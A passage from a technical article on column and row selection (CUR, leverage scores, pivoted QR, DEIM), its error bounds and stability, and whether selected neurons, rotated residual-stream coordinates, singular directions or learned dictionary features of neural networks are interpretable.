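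| CUR algorithm of 2009 | On the order of k log k / ε², and as many rows | 2 + ε | With 98% probability |
| Pivoted QR | k | Grows exponentially with k | Always |
| DEIM | k | √(nk/3) · 2ᵏ, in the spectral norm | Always |

The √(k + 1) bound comes from Deshpande and colleagues, who proved that every matrix has a set of k columns whose squared error is at most k + 1 times the SVD's. They also built a matrix for which no smaller factor works. In the three-neuron table, with k = 1, the bound allows a squared error of 2, and even the worst choice, neuron 1 or 2, stays within it. In other matrices, a bad choice can exceed the bound. When pivoted QR picked the long eleventh neuron, its squared error was 2.5 times the SVD's, above the limit of 2 for k = 1.

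The proof uses volume sampling, which draws sets of columns with probability proportional to the squared volume they span. This favours columns that are long and far from parallel. Later work produced algorithms that choose such a set without random draws, and Cortinovis and Kressner describe one by Osinsky as much simpler than its predecessor. Their own method achieves the bound on average. They prove this for weights that are quick to compute from the singular vectors, without solving a least-squares problem. In the three-neuron table, these weights give a squared error of 1 when the method draws neuron 3, and an error of 4 when it draws either of the others, for an average of exactly 2. Least-squares weights lower the average to 4/3.

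The bound becomes weaker as k grows. If k = 100 and the SVD leaves 1% of the squared size of the table, the bound only guarantees that the columns leave at most 101%, while keeping no columns would leave 100%. A factor of k + 1 is therefore useful only if the SVD leaves less than 1/(k + 1) of the squared size, so for large k the table has to be very close to rank k.

Drineas and colleagues get much closer to the SVD's accuracy by keeping more columns. Their theorem guarantees an error within a factor of 1 + ε of the rank-k SVD's error, but the number of columns required grows like k log k / ε², times a factor that depends on the allowed chance of failure. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, k log k / ε² is about 2,300 before any constants. A layer with 1,000 neurons doesn't have that many columns, so the theorem has no practical value in this case. It is more useful for tables with very many columns,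 or when a larger ε is acceptable.

The theorem's comparison also favors the columns. If we keep 200 columns and compare them with 10 singular vectors, the columns can span 190 more dimensions. This is reasonable if the goal is an accurate approximation made of real columns, but it doesn't show that 10 columns can replace 10 singular vectors, which is closer to what someone arguing for real units would need to show.

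The older additive bounds are also weaker because they only guarantee an error of at most ‖A − Aₖ‖ + ε‖A‖, where Aₖ is the best rank-k approximation. If the SVD's error is 1% of ‖A‖ and ε is 0.1, the additive bound allows an error of 11% of ‖A‖, while the relative bound allows 1.1%.

For CUR, the relative-error theorem of Drineas and colleagues needs on the order of c log c / ε² rows once it has c columns. With the 2,300 columns above, this comes to nearly 1.8 million rows, again before constants. Mahoney and Drineas's algorithm of 2009 needs only as many rows as columns, but its factor is 2 + ε. Dong and colleagues derive this factor by splitting the error into two parts:

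A − CUR = (A − CC⁺A) + CC⁺(A − AR⁺R)

Each part of the error is at most 1 + ε/2 times the SVD's error, so the total is at most 2 + ε times the SVD's error. A somewhat tighter bound holds in the Frobenius norm because the two parts are perpendicular. Their squared norms add, so the factor is at most √2(1 + ε/2).

For DEIM, Sorensen and Embree also give a computable bound for a particular selection. An analyst forms a k-by-k matrix from the entries of the top k right singular vectors that correspond to the selected columns, then inverts it. The spectral-norm error is at most σₖ₊₁ times a factor equal to the largest singular value of the inverse. In the three-neuron table, this factor is 1.22 for neuron 3 and 2.45 for neuron 1, while the actual errors are 1 and 1.41. For CUR, the bound uses the sum of the column and row factors. The calculation works for any selection method, so it can also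 be used to check columns chosen by leverage or pivoted QR.

The exponential bound in the table is far larger than the factors Sorensen and Embree saw in practice. They built an artificial matrix where the factor does grow like 2ᵏ, but found no such growth in extensive tests on other matrices. They compare this to Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve systems of linear equations, which has a similar worst case that rarely occurs.

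### How the methods compare on data

Sorensen and Embree compared the methods on a sparse random matrix with 300,000 rows and 300 columns. DEIM's error stayed close to the smallest possible. Keeping the columns and rows with the highest leverage scores was clearly less accurate, even when the scores used only the ten leading singular vectors. Ten random draws weighted by leverage were also less accurate than DEIM. In 100 further trials, pivoted QR was about as accurate as DEIM.

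This comparison is somewhat unfair to leverage scores. The theorem of Drineas and colleagues relies on keeping more than k columns, while Sorensen and Embree allowed exactly k. They also tested leverage scores that used all 300 singular vectors. If no column of such a matrix is redundant, every column then scores 1, so the ranking is arbitrary. *CUR decomposition* (Cameron, 2021) shows an experiment on text data in which leverage sampling used between two and nine times k columns. The errors were roughly 0.9 to 1.15 times that of the rank-k SVD. The ratio can fall below 1 because the approximation has a higher rank than k. So a few times k columns may be enough in practice, far fewer than the theorem requires.

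Another of Sorensen and Embree's tests used a table of 139 websites about Evansville, Indiana, or Miami, Florida, with one column for each of 15,170 words. All the methods left errors about twice the smallest possible. DEIM's first two columns were "evansville" and "florida", which label the two groups well, but "miami" came sixth and "indiana" nineteenth. The third, fourth and fifth were "spacer", "contact" and "service", which probably come from the websites' layout and menus. Such words help to reproduce the table, but a reader would learn little from them about the websites' subjects.

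Adaptive randomized pivoting, the newest of these methods, has had less testing. Cortinovis and Kressner call their experiments preliminary and leave tuning and efficient implementation to later work. The method's main advantage so far is that it combines a strong bound for exactly k columns with a simple algorithm. For a single run on a moderately sized table, pivoted QR and DEIM are still reasonable choices, since they are easy to compute and were accurate in the tests.

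### Outliers, duplicates and close calls

A selection can have a small error and still be a poor guide to which columns matter. One common cause is an outlier. Suppose we add a third input to the three-neuron table, on which neuron 1 has an activation of 3 and the others are inactive:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

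For k = 1, the leverage score of neuron 1 rises from 0.17 to 0.98, and that of neuron 3 falls from 0.67 to 0.02. The new input would also dominate a selection of rows, with a leverage score of 0.88. By the usual standard, squared error, neuron 1 is now the better choice. Keeping it leaves an error of 2.9 out of 13, close to the SVD's 2.88, while keeping neuron 3 leaves 10. But squared error gives large activations a great deal of weight, so one input can outweigh the other two.

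Whether a high-leverage input is worth selecting depends on whether it is a rare but genuine case or a recording error. Statisticians treat high leverage as a warning sign, so an analyst who selects columns or rows by leverage should inspect them closely before treating them as representative.

Near-duplicate columns also make the list of selected neurons unstable. Tiny differences between them determine which one a deterministic method selects, although the choice barely affects the approximation.

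Leverage scores can also change abruptly when two singular values are close. If two neurons have columns (1, 0) and (0, 0.99), their leverage scores for k = 1 are 1 and 0. If a slightly different sample changes the second column to (0, 1.01), the scores become 0 and 1. A large gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁ protects against this, so k is best chosen at such a gap if the table has one.

Sorensen and Embree found a case where DEIM selected very different rows but the error hardly changed. When they replaced the large random matrix's exact singular vectors with a quick approximation, 20 of the 30 selected rows and 3 of the 30 columns changed, but the error never differed by more than about 10%. A better approximation, which needed only one more pass in each direction, changed none of the rows and two of the columns. Either set of rows would work for a compact approximation, but a list of the 30 most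 important rows would depend heavily on which singular vectors were used.

Theory supports the idea that the approximation is more stable than the choice of columns. *CUR Decompositions, Approximations, and Perturbations* considers a rank-k matrix with added noise and bounds how far the CUR approximation can be from the noiseless matrix. For small noise, the additional error is roughly proportional to the noise, plus a term that grows with the square of the noise divided by σₖ, the k-th singular value. The bound is therefore weaker when σₖ is small. It also applies only to the approximation, and many different sets of columns can satisfy it.

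### Measuring stability by resampling

The simplest way to find out how much a selection depends on the sample is to select columns from many slightly different samples. If collecting new data is too expensive, an analyst can imitate new samples with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that draws rows from the existing table:

1. Draw m rows at random with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all.
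2. Select k columns from the new table with the same method and settings.
3. Use the drawn rows to compute the weights that rebuild the other columns, and measure the error on the rows that were left out (about 37% of them in a large table).
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, and record how often each column is selected.

The table with the outlier has only 27 possible draws, so we can work them all out. If we always keep the neuron with the smallest error and break ties at random, neuron 1 is chosen 72% of the time, neuron 3 26% and neuron 2 2%. Neuron 1 is chosen in every draw that includes the third input, so neuron 3 is chosen only when that input is missing. If we removed the third input from the original table, neuron 3 would be chosen 75% of the time. The bootstrap shows that the choice between neurons 1 and 3 depends mainly on one input, which a single run of the selection method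 would not show.

For larger selections, it helps to compare the number of columns two runs share with the number expected by chance. Two random sets of k columns out of n share k²/n on average. In Sorensen and Embree's test, the two runs shared 27 of 30 columns, where chance would give 3. The selection of rows was unstable, with only 10 of 30 shared, but this was still far more than chance would give, which is almost none because the matrix had 300,000 rows.

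Duplicates can make these counts misleading. If ten neurons are near-copies and each run selects one of them, each neuron appears in only about 10% of the runs, even though the group appears in all of them. Grouping highly correlated columns first, then counting how often each group is selected, helps avoid this.

Methods that use random draws should also be run several times on the same table, so that their own randomness isn't mistaken for sensitivity to the data. If each row is a token from a longer text, the bootstrap should draw whole texts. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so drawing them separately makes the samples too similar and the selection look more stable than it is.

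## What changes when the matrix holds learned activations?

The selection methods run on an activation matrix just as they do on a table of genes, but the argument for using them is harder to transfer. It depends on the assumptions that each column already means something, that mixtures of columns usually don't, and that a few columns can reproduce the rest. A network's designers choose how many columns a layer has, but the contents of those columns are learned in training, so all three assumptions need checking again.

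### Neurons have numbers instead of names

A researcher has to guess what a neuron responds to from the inputs that activate it most, then check the guess by ablating the neuron. Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of work into three steps: splitting the network into components, hypothesizing what each component does, and testing the hypothesis. An analyst working with a table of genes starts after others have done all three steps, but with activations, column selection helps only with the first.

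Sometimes no simple hypothesis about a neuron is true, because the neuron is polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem for attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, and conclude that networks don't naturally divide into their architectural parts. They also mention a small transformer whose function was clear but not one anybody would think to look for. It learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number) using a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

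A label found this way may also be hard to reuse, because separately trained networks have no common numbering of their units, whereas another laboratory can measure the same gene. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) tried to match the coordinates of the residual stream between pairs of language models. Fine-tuning mostly left the coordinates in their original places. Between models from different pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no one-to-one matching of all the coordinates held up on new data, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of them had a stable partner. MLP neurons may match better or worse than these residual stream coordinates. Still, a researcher who has labelled one model's units will probably have to repeat much of the work for the next model.

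### The residual stream can be rotated

For the residual stream, it isn't even clear that the columns are the right things to label. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that a transformer computes exactly the same function after any rotation of its residual stream, provided that the surrounding weights change to match. Let X be the matrix of residual-stream activations and Q an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. The construction has four steps:

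1. Multiply the embedding matrix by Q, so that the stream starts as XQ instead of X.
2. Multiply every weight matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ. Since (XQ)(QᵀW) = XW, each attention block and MLP receives the same numbers as before.
3. Multiply every weight matrix that writes to the stream by Q. A block that used to add Z now adds ZQ, and the sum is (X + Z)Q.
4. Multiply the last matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, by Qᵀ. This undoes the rotation.

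Transformers also normalise the stream before each block reads it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides every row by its length, up to a constant. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace Q, and even the singular values of the activation matrix would then be arbitrary. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts each row's average. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

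Elhage and colleagues tried the rotation on a trained model that used a version of RMSNorm. A random rotation raised the loss slightly on average because of rounding, but by far less than the loss varies between training runs with different random seeds.

To see what this does to column selection, take the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the previous section and rotate the first two by 45 degrees:

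| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

The squared singular values are still 3 and 1, so the SVD leaves the same error as before. But column 1 is now parallel to column 3. Keeping only column 1 now leaves a squared error of 1, the smallest possible, instead of 2. Keeping only column 2 leaves 3 instead of 2. If these were coordinates of a residual stream, the network would behave identically in both cases, so we can't learn anything about what it computes from the ranking of the columns.

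We can also rotate by V, the matrix of right singular vectors. Since A = UΣVᵀ, the rotated matrix is AV = UΣ, so its actual columns are the original matrix's left singular vectors multiplied by their singular values. Ashkboos and colleagues use nearly this construction to shrink language models. They rotate the activations between blocks onto their principal components, then delete the least important columns together with the weights that use them. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its zero-shot performance. In a residual stream, then, whether a scaled singular vector is also an actual column depends on the coordinates in which the model was saved.

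### Outlier coordinates

In trained models, the coordinates of the residual stream aren't interchangeable. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers some coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the coordinates were chosen at random, a large feature would be spread across all of them. With 1,280 coordinates, as in the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, each would typically get about 1/√1280, or 3%, of the feature's size.

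Elhage and colleagues measured the effect by treating the coordinates of one activation as a sample of numbers and computing its kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. The coordinates of a vector pointing in a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If 1,279 coordinates follow that curve and one more is 20 times their typical size, the kurtosis is about 74. The real activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

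They then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike didn't remove them, and if anything made them more extreme. Rounding errors also seemed an unlikely cause, because the rotated model would have performed worse if it had relied on particular coordinates to limit them. Next, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis close to 3. The outliers reappeared in the blocks' internal coordinates when all the blocks shared one rotation, but mostly disappeared when each block had its own. The model therefore doesn't seem to need the outliers, which seem to arise because many layers train in the same coordinates. That left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause, and the later experiment with plain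 stochastic gradient descent supports this explanation.

A selection method applied to a raw residual stream would probably pick the outlier coordinates early, because their columns have large norms. *QuaRot* (2024) removes these outliers by rotating the language model, which leaves its output unchanged and makes it easier to store with four bits per number. An outlier coordinate may still be worth explaining, but its size mostly reflects how the model was trained.

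There is a second, weaker reason to regard the coordinates as special. In many models, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Suppose that two coordinates have gains of 1 and 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the network would have to multiply them by the matrix

| | |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |

and a list of separate gains can't do that. Sweeney proves that if the gains stay where they are, only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs preserves the network, as long as no two coordinates share the same gains in every layer. In five public models that Sweeney checked, no two did. But the gains can also be merged into the next weight matrix. The output stays the same, and every rotation is then possible again. The gains therefore single out the coordinates only for someone who insists on keeping the model in its original format.

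### What a nonlinearity leaves free

The hidden activations of an MLP are better suited to column selection than the residual stream is. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect them, because the MLP still receives the same numbers. We also can't rotate the hidden activations themselves without changing what the network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists which changes each kind of component allows. A purely linear layer allows any invertible transformation and RMSNorm allows rotations, but an MLP with the smooth nonlinearity GELU allows only reordering its neurons, with the weights on both sides reordered to match. This doesn't affect column selection, which doesn't depend on the order of the columns.

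Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can make a neuron ten times as active and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's output. We can also split the neuron into two copies, one taking 30% of the input and the other 70%, that together have the same effect as the original. A selection method would then have two parallel columns to choose from instead of one.

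Gated MLPs, which are standard in current language models, also allow rescaling, but only of one part of each neuron. A neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which passes through the nonlinearity, and a value, which doesn't. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that the value can be multiplied by any nonzero number, because dividing the neuron's down-projection weights by the same number cancels the change exactly. Since that number can be negative, even the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. The gate can't be rescaled this way in a SwiGLU layer, the usual gated design, because doubling the input to its nonlinearity doesn't double the output, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains.

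Rescaling strongly affects leverage scores. If we multiply the first column of the original three-neuron table by 10, its score for k = 1 rises from 1/6 to about 0.99, and the third column's falls from 2/3 to 0.01. Keeping the first neuron now also gives a lower reconstruction error than keeping the third, 2 out of 103 compared with 50.5. Yet the network still computes the same thing if the next layer's weight for the first neuron is divided by 10.

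Training depends on how a network's neurons are scaled. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues that no standard optimizer treats rescaled versions of a network alike. In one experiment on a 48-layer SwiGLU model, after a modest rescaling, ordinary training did almost 35 points worse in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than a method designed to correct for the rescaling, although this compares single runs. A neuron's scale is therefore evidence about how training went, but a poor measure of how much the neuron matters. Scores based on weight gradients are also unreliable. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), rescaling a gated neuron changes the raw gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights by inverse factors. Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient with respect to that activation avoids the problem, because rescaling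 changes the two by factors that cancel.

### Selecting neurons for the next layer's input

Dividing every column by its length before selecting undoes the factor of 10, but it also makes a neuron that barely affects the network look as large as one that affects it strongly.

A better fix is to measure the error after the next layer's weights. El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, do this to remove neurons from trained networks. If W holds the next layer's weights, they choose a set S of at most k neurons, and new weights W̃ for them, to minimise

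‖AW − A_S W̃‖²

where A_S keeps the columns in S and sets the others to zero. AW is what the next layer receives from the full layer, so the method asks for neurons that can reproduce this input. In an MLP block of a transformer, AW is the block's output, up to a constant.

Suppose the next layer adds up our three neurons with weights of 1, so it receives 2 on both inputs. Neuron 3 alone reproduces this with a weight of 2. That is its own weight of 1 plus ½ for each of the other two neurons, because ½ times neuron 3 is the best approximation of either. Neuron 1 alone can only produce (2, 0), which leaves a squared error of 4. Multiplying neuron 1 by 10 and its weight by 0.1 changes neither AW nor what neuron 1 can produce, so the errors remain 0 and 4 and neuron 3 is still the right choice.

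The best neuron to select depends on what the next layer receives. With weights of 5, 1 and 0, the next layer receives (5, 1), and neuron 1 becomes the better choice, with an error of 1 compared with 8 for neuron 3. This seems right for a network, because a neuron matters through its effect on later layers. Finding the best set is again NP-hard, so El Halabi and colleagues select neurons greedily.

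The columns this method selects still depend on how the coordinates are rotated. After the 45-degree rotation above, column 1 can produce (2, 2) exactly, so its error falls from 4 to 0. In a residual stream, the selection would therefore depend on arbitrary coordinates. Selecting columns makes more sense for the hidden activations of an MLP, whose coordinates aren't arbitrary. This difference may explain why Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits among these activations than among the coordinates of the MLP output.

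### More features than neurons

Even in a layer with a privileged basis, the things we want to name may not correspond to single neurons. The clearest demonstration comes from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. They generated inputs x with n artificial features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze these into m numbers and then recover them:

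h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimised the squared error of each feature, weighted by its importance. One series had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the network stored more than five once the features became rare, beginning with pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A negative bias b helps because it lets the ReLU set small interference to zero.

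Superposition explains how a few columns can reproduce a layer while none of them matches a concept. For example, five features might be arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, and the layer's activation matrix might have 100 columns, each a different mixture of those two dimensions. Any two columns that aren't multiples of each other reproduce the other 98 exactly. But no two of the five features point along the same line, so every column is nonzero for at least four of them. The SVD doesn't find the features either. If they occur equally often and one at a time, the two singular values are equal, and any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the singular vectors.

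In the original argument, a few columns that reproduced the table were useful because each already had a meaning. Here, we can infer from a perfect reconstruction only that the activations lie in a plane, not that there are five features or which directions they point in.

An MLP neuron can do better than these coordinates because its nonlinearity can keep it inactive until its input passes a threshold. Elhage and colleagues tested this by also applying a ReLU to the hidden layer, with 10 features and 5 neurons. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss. With common features, many neurons represented exactly one feature each. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds. A weakness of this toy model is that the extra ReLU doesn't help the network, which tends to avoid using it. So they also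 trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires a nonlinearity. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, a 40-neuron network represented more than 40 features.

A network sometimes represents a mixture of features because the mixture is useful. When two features tend to occur together and the toy network has room for only one, it stores their first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discards their difference. Elhage and colleagues suggest that PCA describes a layer better when its features are more correlated, and superposition when they are more rarely active. This weakens the assumption that mixtures of columns are usually meaningless.

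Superposition also makes it harder to read a unit's meaning from the weights. In a toy network without superposition, the output for the first feature depends only on that feature, so its weights are (1, 0, 0, …). Superposition changes them to something like (1, ε, −ε, …), where the small entries are only a side effect of overlapping directions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole. They studied attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on one example at a time, mainly to avoid such weights.

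### Sampled activations rotate with the space

Selecting rows, which correspond to inputs, avoids the rotation problem. If we rebuild A from a few of its rows, A ≈ ZR, then rotating the activations by Q gives AQ ≈ Z(RQ), with the same inputs, weights Z and error. Rotation also preserves the rows' lengths and the angles between them, so methods that select rows by leverage or pivoted QR will pick the same inputs in any rotated copy of the model. A list of selected inputs therefore describes the network itself, while a list of residual-stream coordinates also depends on the arbitrary choice of basis.

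Rescaling a single neuron still changes the angles between rows. In the three-neuron table, the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are 60 degrees apart. If we multiply the first neuron's activations by 10, the angle grows to 86 degrees. Someone selecting inputs can avoid this by using the residual stream, or by using the rows of AW instead of those of A.

We also know which text produced each sampled activation, and this serves as something like a label. The yeast profiles were labelled by treatment in the same way, but Kuruvilla and colleagues wanted each treatment to affect a single pathway, and few texts are that specific. The activation for a word in a sentence reflects the word's meaning, its grammatical role, the language and topic of the text, and the network's predictions about what comes next. If features are directions, the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by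 how active its feature is. In the pentagon, an input that activates two neighbouring features equally gives a vector halfway between their directions, which matches neither. Knowing the text narrows down which features the vector contains, but doesn't separate them.

### CUR has not had this test

There appears to be no published work that applies a CUR decomposition to a network's activations and then tests whether people can interpret the selected rows and columns. Sharkey and colleagues list PCA, the SVD and non-negative matrix factorisation (which approximates a table by a product of two matrices without negative entries) as ways to reduce the dimensions of activations, but not CUR. Engineers do use CUR on language models, but for compression. *CURing Large Models* (2025) uses it to compress the models, and *Value-Guided KV Compression for LLMs via Approximated CUR Decomposition* (2025)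 applies an approximate version to the key-value cache, which stores activations from earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them. Such work can show that the selected parts preserve a model's performance, but they can do this even if none of them has a clear meaning, as the pentagon illustrates.

The closest work in interpretability selects only rows. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build a dictionary from sampled activations, adding an activation whenever the dictionary reconstructs it too poorly. For columns, the evidence on interpretability comes mostly from studies that compare neurons with other directions, without a selection step.

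## Are neurons easier to interpret than singular or random directions?

In the vision networks where researchers have tested this most directly, neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, and directions learned from the activations are somewhat easier still. Singular directions are harder to rank, because researchers who study them in language models have seldom scored neurons the same way. All these comparisons also depend on a measure of interpretability, and partly random directions can score highly on the most common measures.

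Researchers can study any direction the way they study a neuron, by looking up the inputs with the highest values. For a direction v and a sampled activation x, the value is the dot product x·v, which measures how far x extends along v.

### Random directions in vision networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ranked held-out images by the activation of single units and by the dot product of each image's activations with random directions. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, an early image classifier. In both networks, the top images for units and for random directions shared a visible feature, such as a round stroke at the top of the digit. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

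The images were judged by eye and not scored. The top images for a direction can also look alike even when the direction has no special role in the network. If the network gives all the 2s similar activations, a random direction that ranks one 2 highly will tend to rank the others highly too. In the digit experiment, one of the random directions picked out almost nothing but 2s.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual impressions with a count. Their method has four steps:

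1. Run the network on images in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, including objects, parts, textures and colours.
2. For each unit, mark the places in the images where its activation is in the top 0.5%.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked places share with the concept by the total area that either of them covers.
4. If this ratio exceeds 0.04 for at least one concept, count the unit as a detector of the concept with the highest ratio.

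A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector. The threshold is low, since a marked area and a concept of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

*Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* (2017) counts how many concepts have a detector among the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. After a random rotation of the layer's activations, 80% fewer concepts had a detector, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation removed no information, because the next layer could undo it. But each rotated unit mixes all 256 original units, with typical weights of about 1/16, so a unit that detects lamps contributes only a little to any rotated unit. A follow-up,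 *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in the number of concepts with a detector in both of the networks it tested.

This is good evidence against the view that any direction is as interpretable as a neuron. We'd also expect a result like this if the nonlinearity makes features tend to line up with the coordinate axes. It doesn't show that neurons are the best available directions, since random directions are a weak baseline, and Bau and colleagues mention that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units.

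The count depends on the accuracy of the automatic labels. Bau and colleagues checked them on units that already had human-written descriptions raters agreed with, which included 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer. For those 194 units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were only 37% and 82%, partly because the list of concepts has few words for simple patterns. The rotation experiment used the fifth layer, where the automatic labels were most reliable.

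### Neurons and learned mixtures, judged by people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned directions in an experiment with 481 people recruited online. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then decided which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The task is easy when the unit responds to one recognisable pattern and hard when it is polysemantic.

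The experiments used 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, collected the whole layer's activations on them, and used non-negative matrix factorisation to learn a dictionary of ten atoms. They kept the atom that was most often the strongest on those images. This paired each neuron with a mixture of neurons from the same layer that responded to similar images.

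| Experiment | Neurons | Learned atoms |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments tried to correct a flaw in the original task, which earlier studies had also used. If the strongly activating images show fish and the others show dogs, a participant can solve the trial by picking the fish, without noticing what the unit actually responds to. Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related categories, which widened the gap for ResNet50 from about 5 points to 9. When they looked through the trials themselves, they found signs that the correction had worked only partly.

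If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, their 76.2% score for neurons means that they recognised it in about 52% of trials, and their 85.1% score for atoms means about 70%. Atoms were clearly easier to recognise, but people could still make sense of many neurons.

Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the classifier's output was to each unit. The atoms mattered as much as their partner neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16, so they were not easier to interpret merely because they were irrelevant to the network. The atoms' advantage also grew in deeper layers. Their scores rose significantly with depth in both networks, while the neurons' scores showed no significant trend after correction for multiple comparisons.

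The choice of basis affects which network looks more interpretable. The two networks scored about the same on neurons, but ResNet50 scored higher on atoms. Its atoms were also spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater superposition. If so, comparing networks only by their neurons would underrate a network that stores clear patterns across several neurons.

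The design somewhat favours the atoms. Each came from a separate dictionary fitted to one neuron's top images, which gave the method ten candidate directions per neuron. A dictionary for a whole layer would have to cover all the layer's images, and Colin and colleagues leave that test to future work. They also didn't test random directions, so we can't tell how much better the neurons scored than random mixtures would have on this task.

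According to Colin and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) also found dictionary features much more interpretable than neurons in an earlier comparison of 162 units in a language model, though a single author did all the rating.

These results count against the premise that a mixture of columns usually has no comparable meaning, because people recognise some mixtures of neurons more easily than the neurons themselves. But the mixtures in Colin and colleagues' study could only add neurons together. Singular vectors can also subtract, as in the earlier combination of age, height and income, so the result may not extend to them.

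### Comparisons scored by language models

Studies with people are slow, so language model researchers often use automated scores. One model reads texts on which a unit is active and writes a short explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict the unit's activity on other texts, and the score measures how good these predictions are.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) used this approach to compare single coordinates, random directions, PCA directions, SAE features and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. SAE features scored highest overall, but their lead shrank in the later layers.

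This comparison is more relevant to PCA than to neurons. Its main results concern the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons. The residual stream can be rotated freely, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to do much better than random directions. A high-variance PCA direction can combine several common or large features, so a low score for PCA is unsurprising under superposition.

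### Singular directions of attention heads

Recent work that reads singular directions in transformers mostly starts from the weights instead of the activations. An attention head decides how strongly one token should draw on another by computing a score from their activations r and s, here written as columns:

rᵀΩs = σ₁(r·u₁)(v₁·s) + σ₂(r·u₂)(v₂·s) + …

The right-hand side uses the SVD of Ω, a matrix formed from the head's learned weights. Each term is large only if r points along uₖ and s points along vₖ, so each pair of singular vectors acts as a matching rule between two tokens. The singular vectors of A depend on what varies in the data, while those of Ω depend on what the head responds to, so good results for one kind don't carry over to the other.

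*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposed the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small into singular directions. Each direction got a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights were trained to preserve the model's predictions on one task while setting as many weights as possible to zero. One task used sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", which should continue with "Jerry". With about 9% of the directions, the model got 70% of the answers right, compared with 79% for the full model. On a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", it got 75% right with about 3% of the directions, compared with 77% for the full model. On a third task, in which the model has to continue with a larger number, the reduced model kept about 5% of the directions, but its exact-match score was only 0.33.

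The singular directions that training selected reproduced the model's behaviour much better than random ones or those with the largest singular values. This is better evidence for training the selection than for using singular directions as the basis, because a trained selection would probably beat a random one in many bases. A stronger control would train the same weights on a rotated set of directions.

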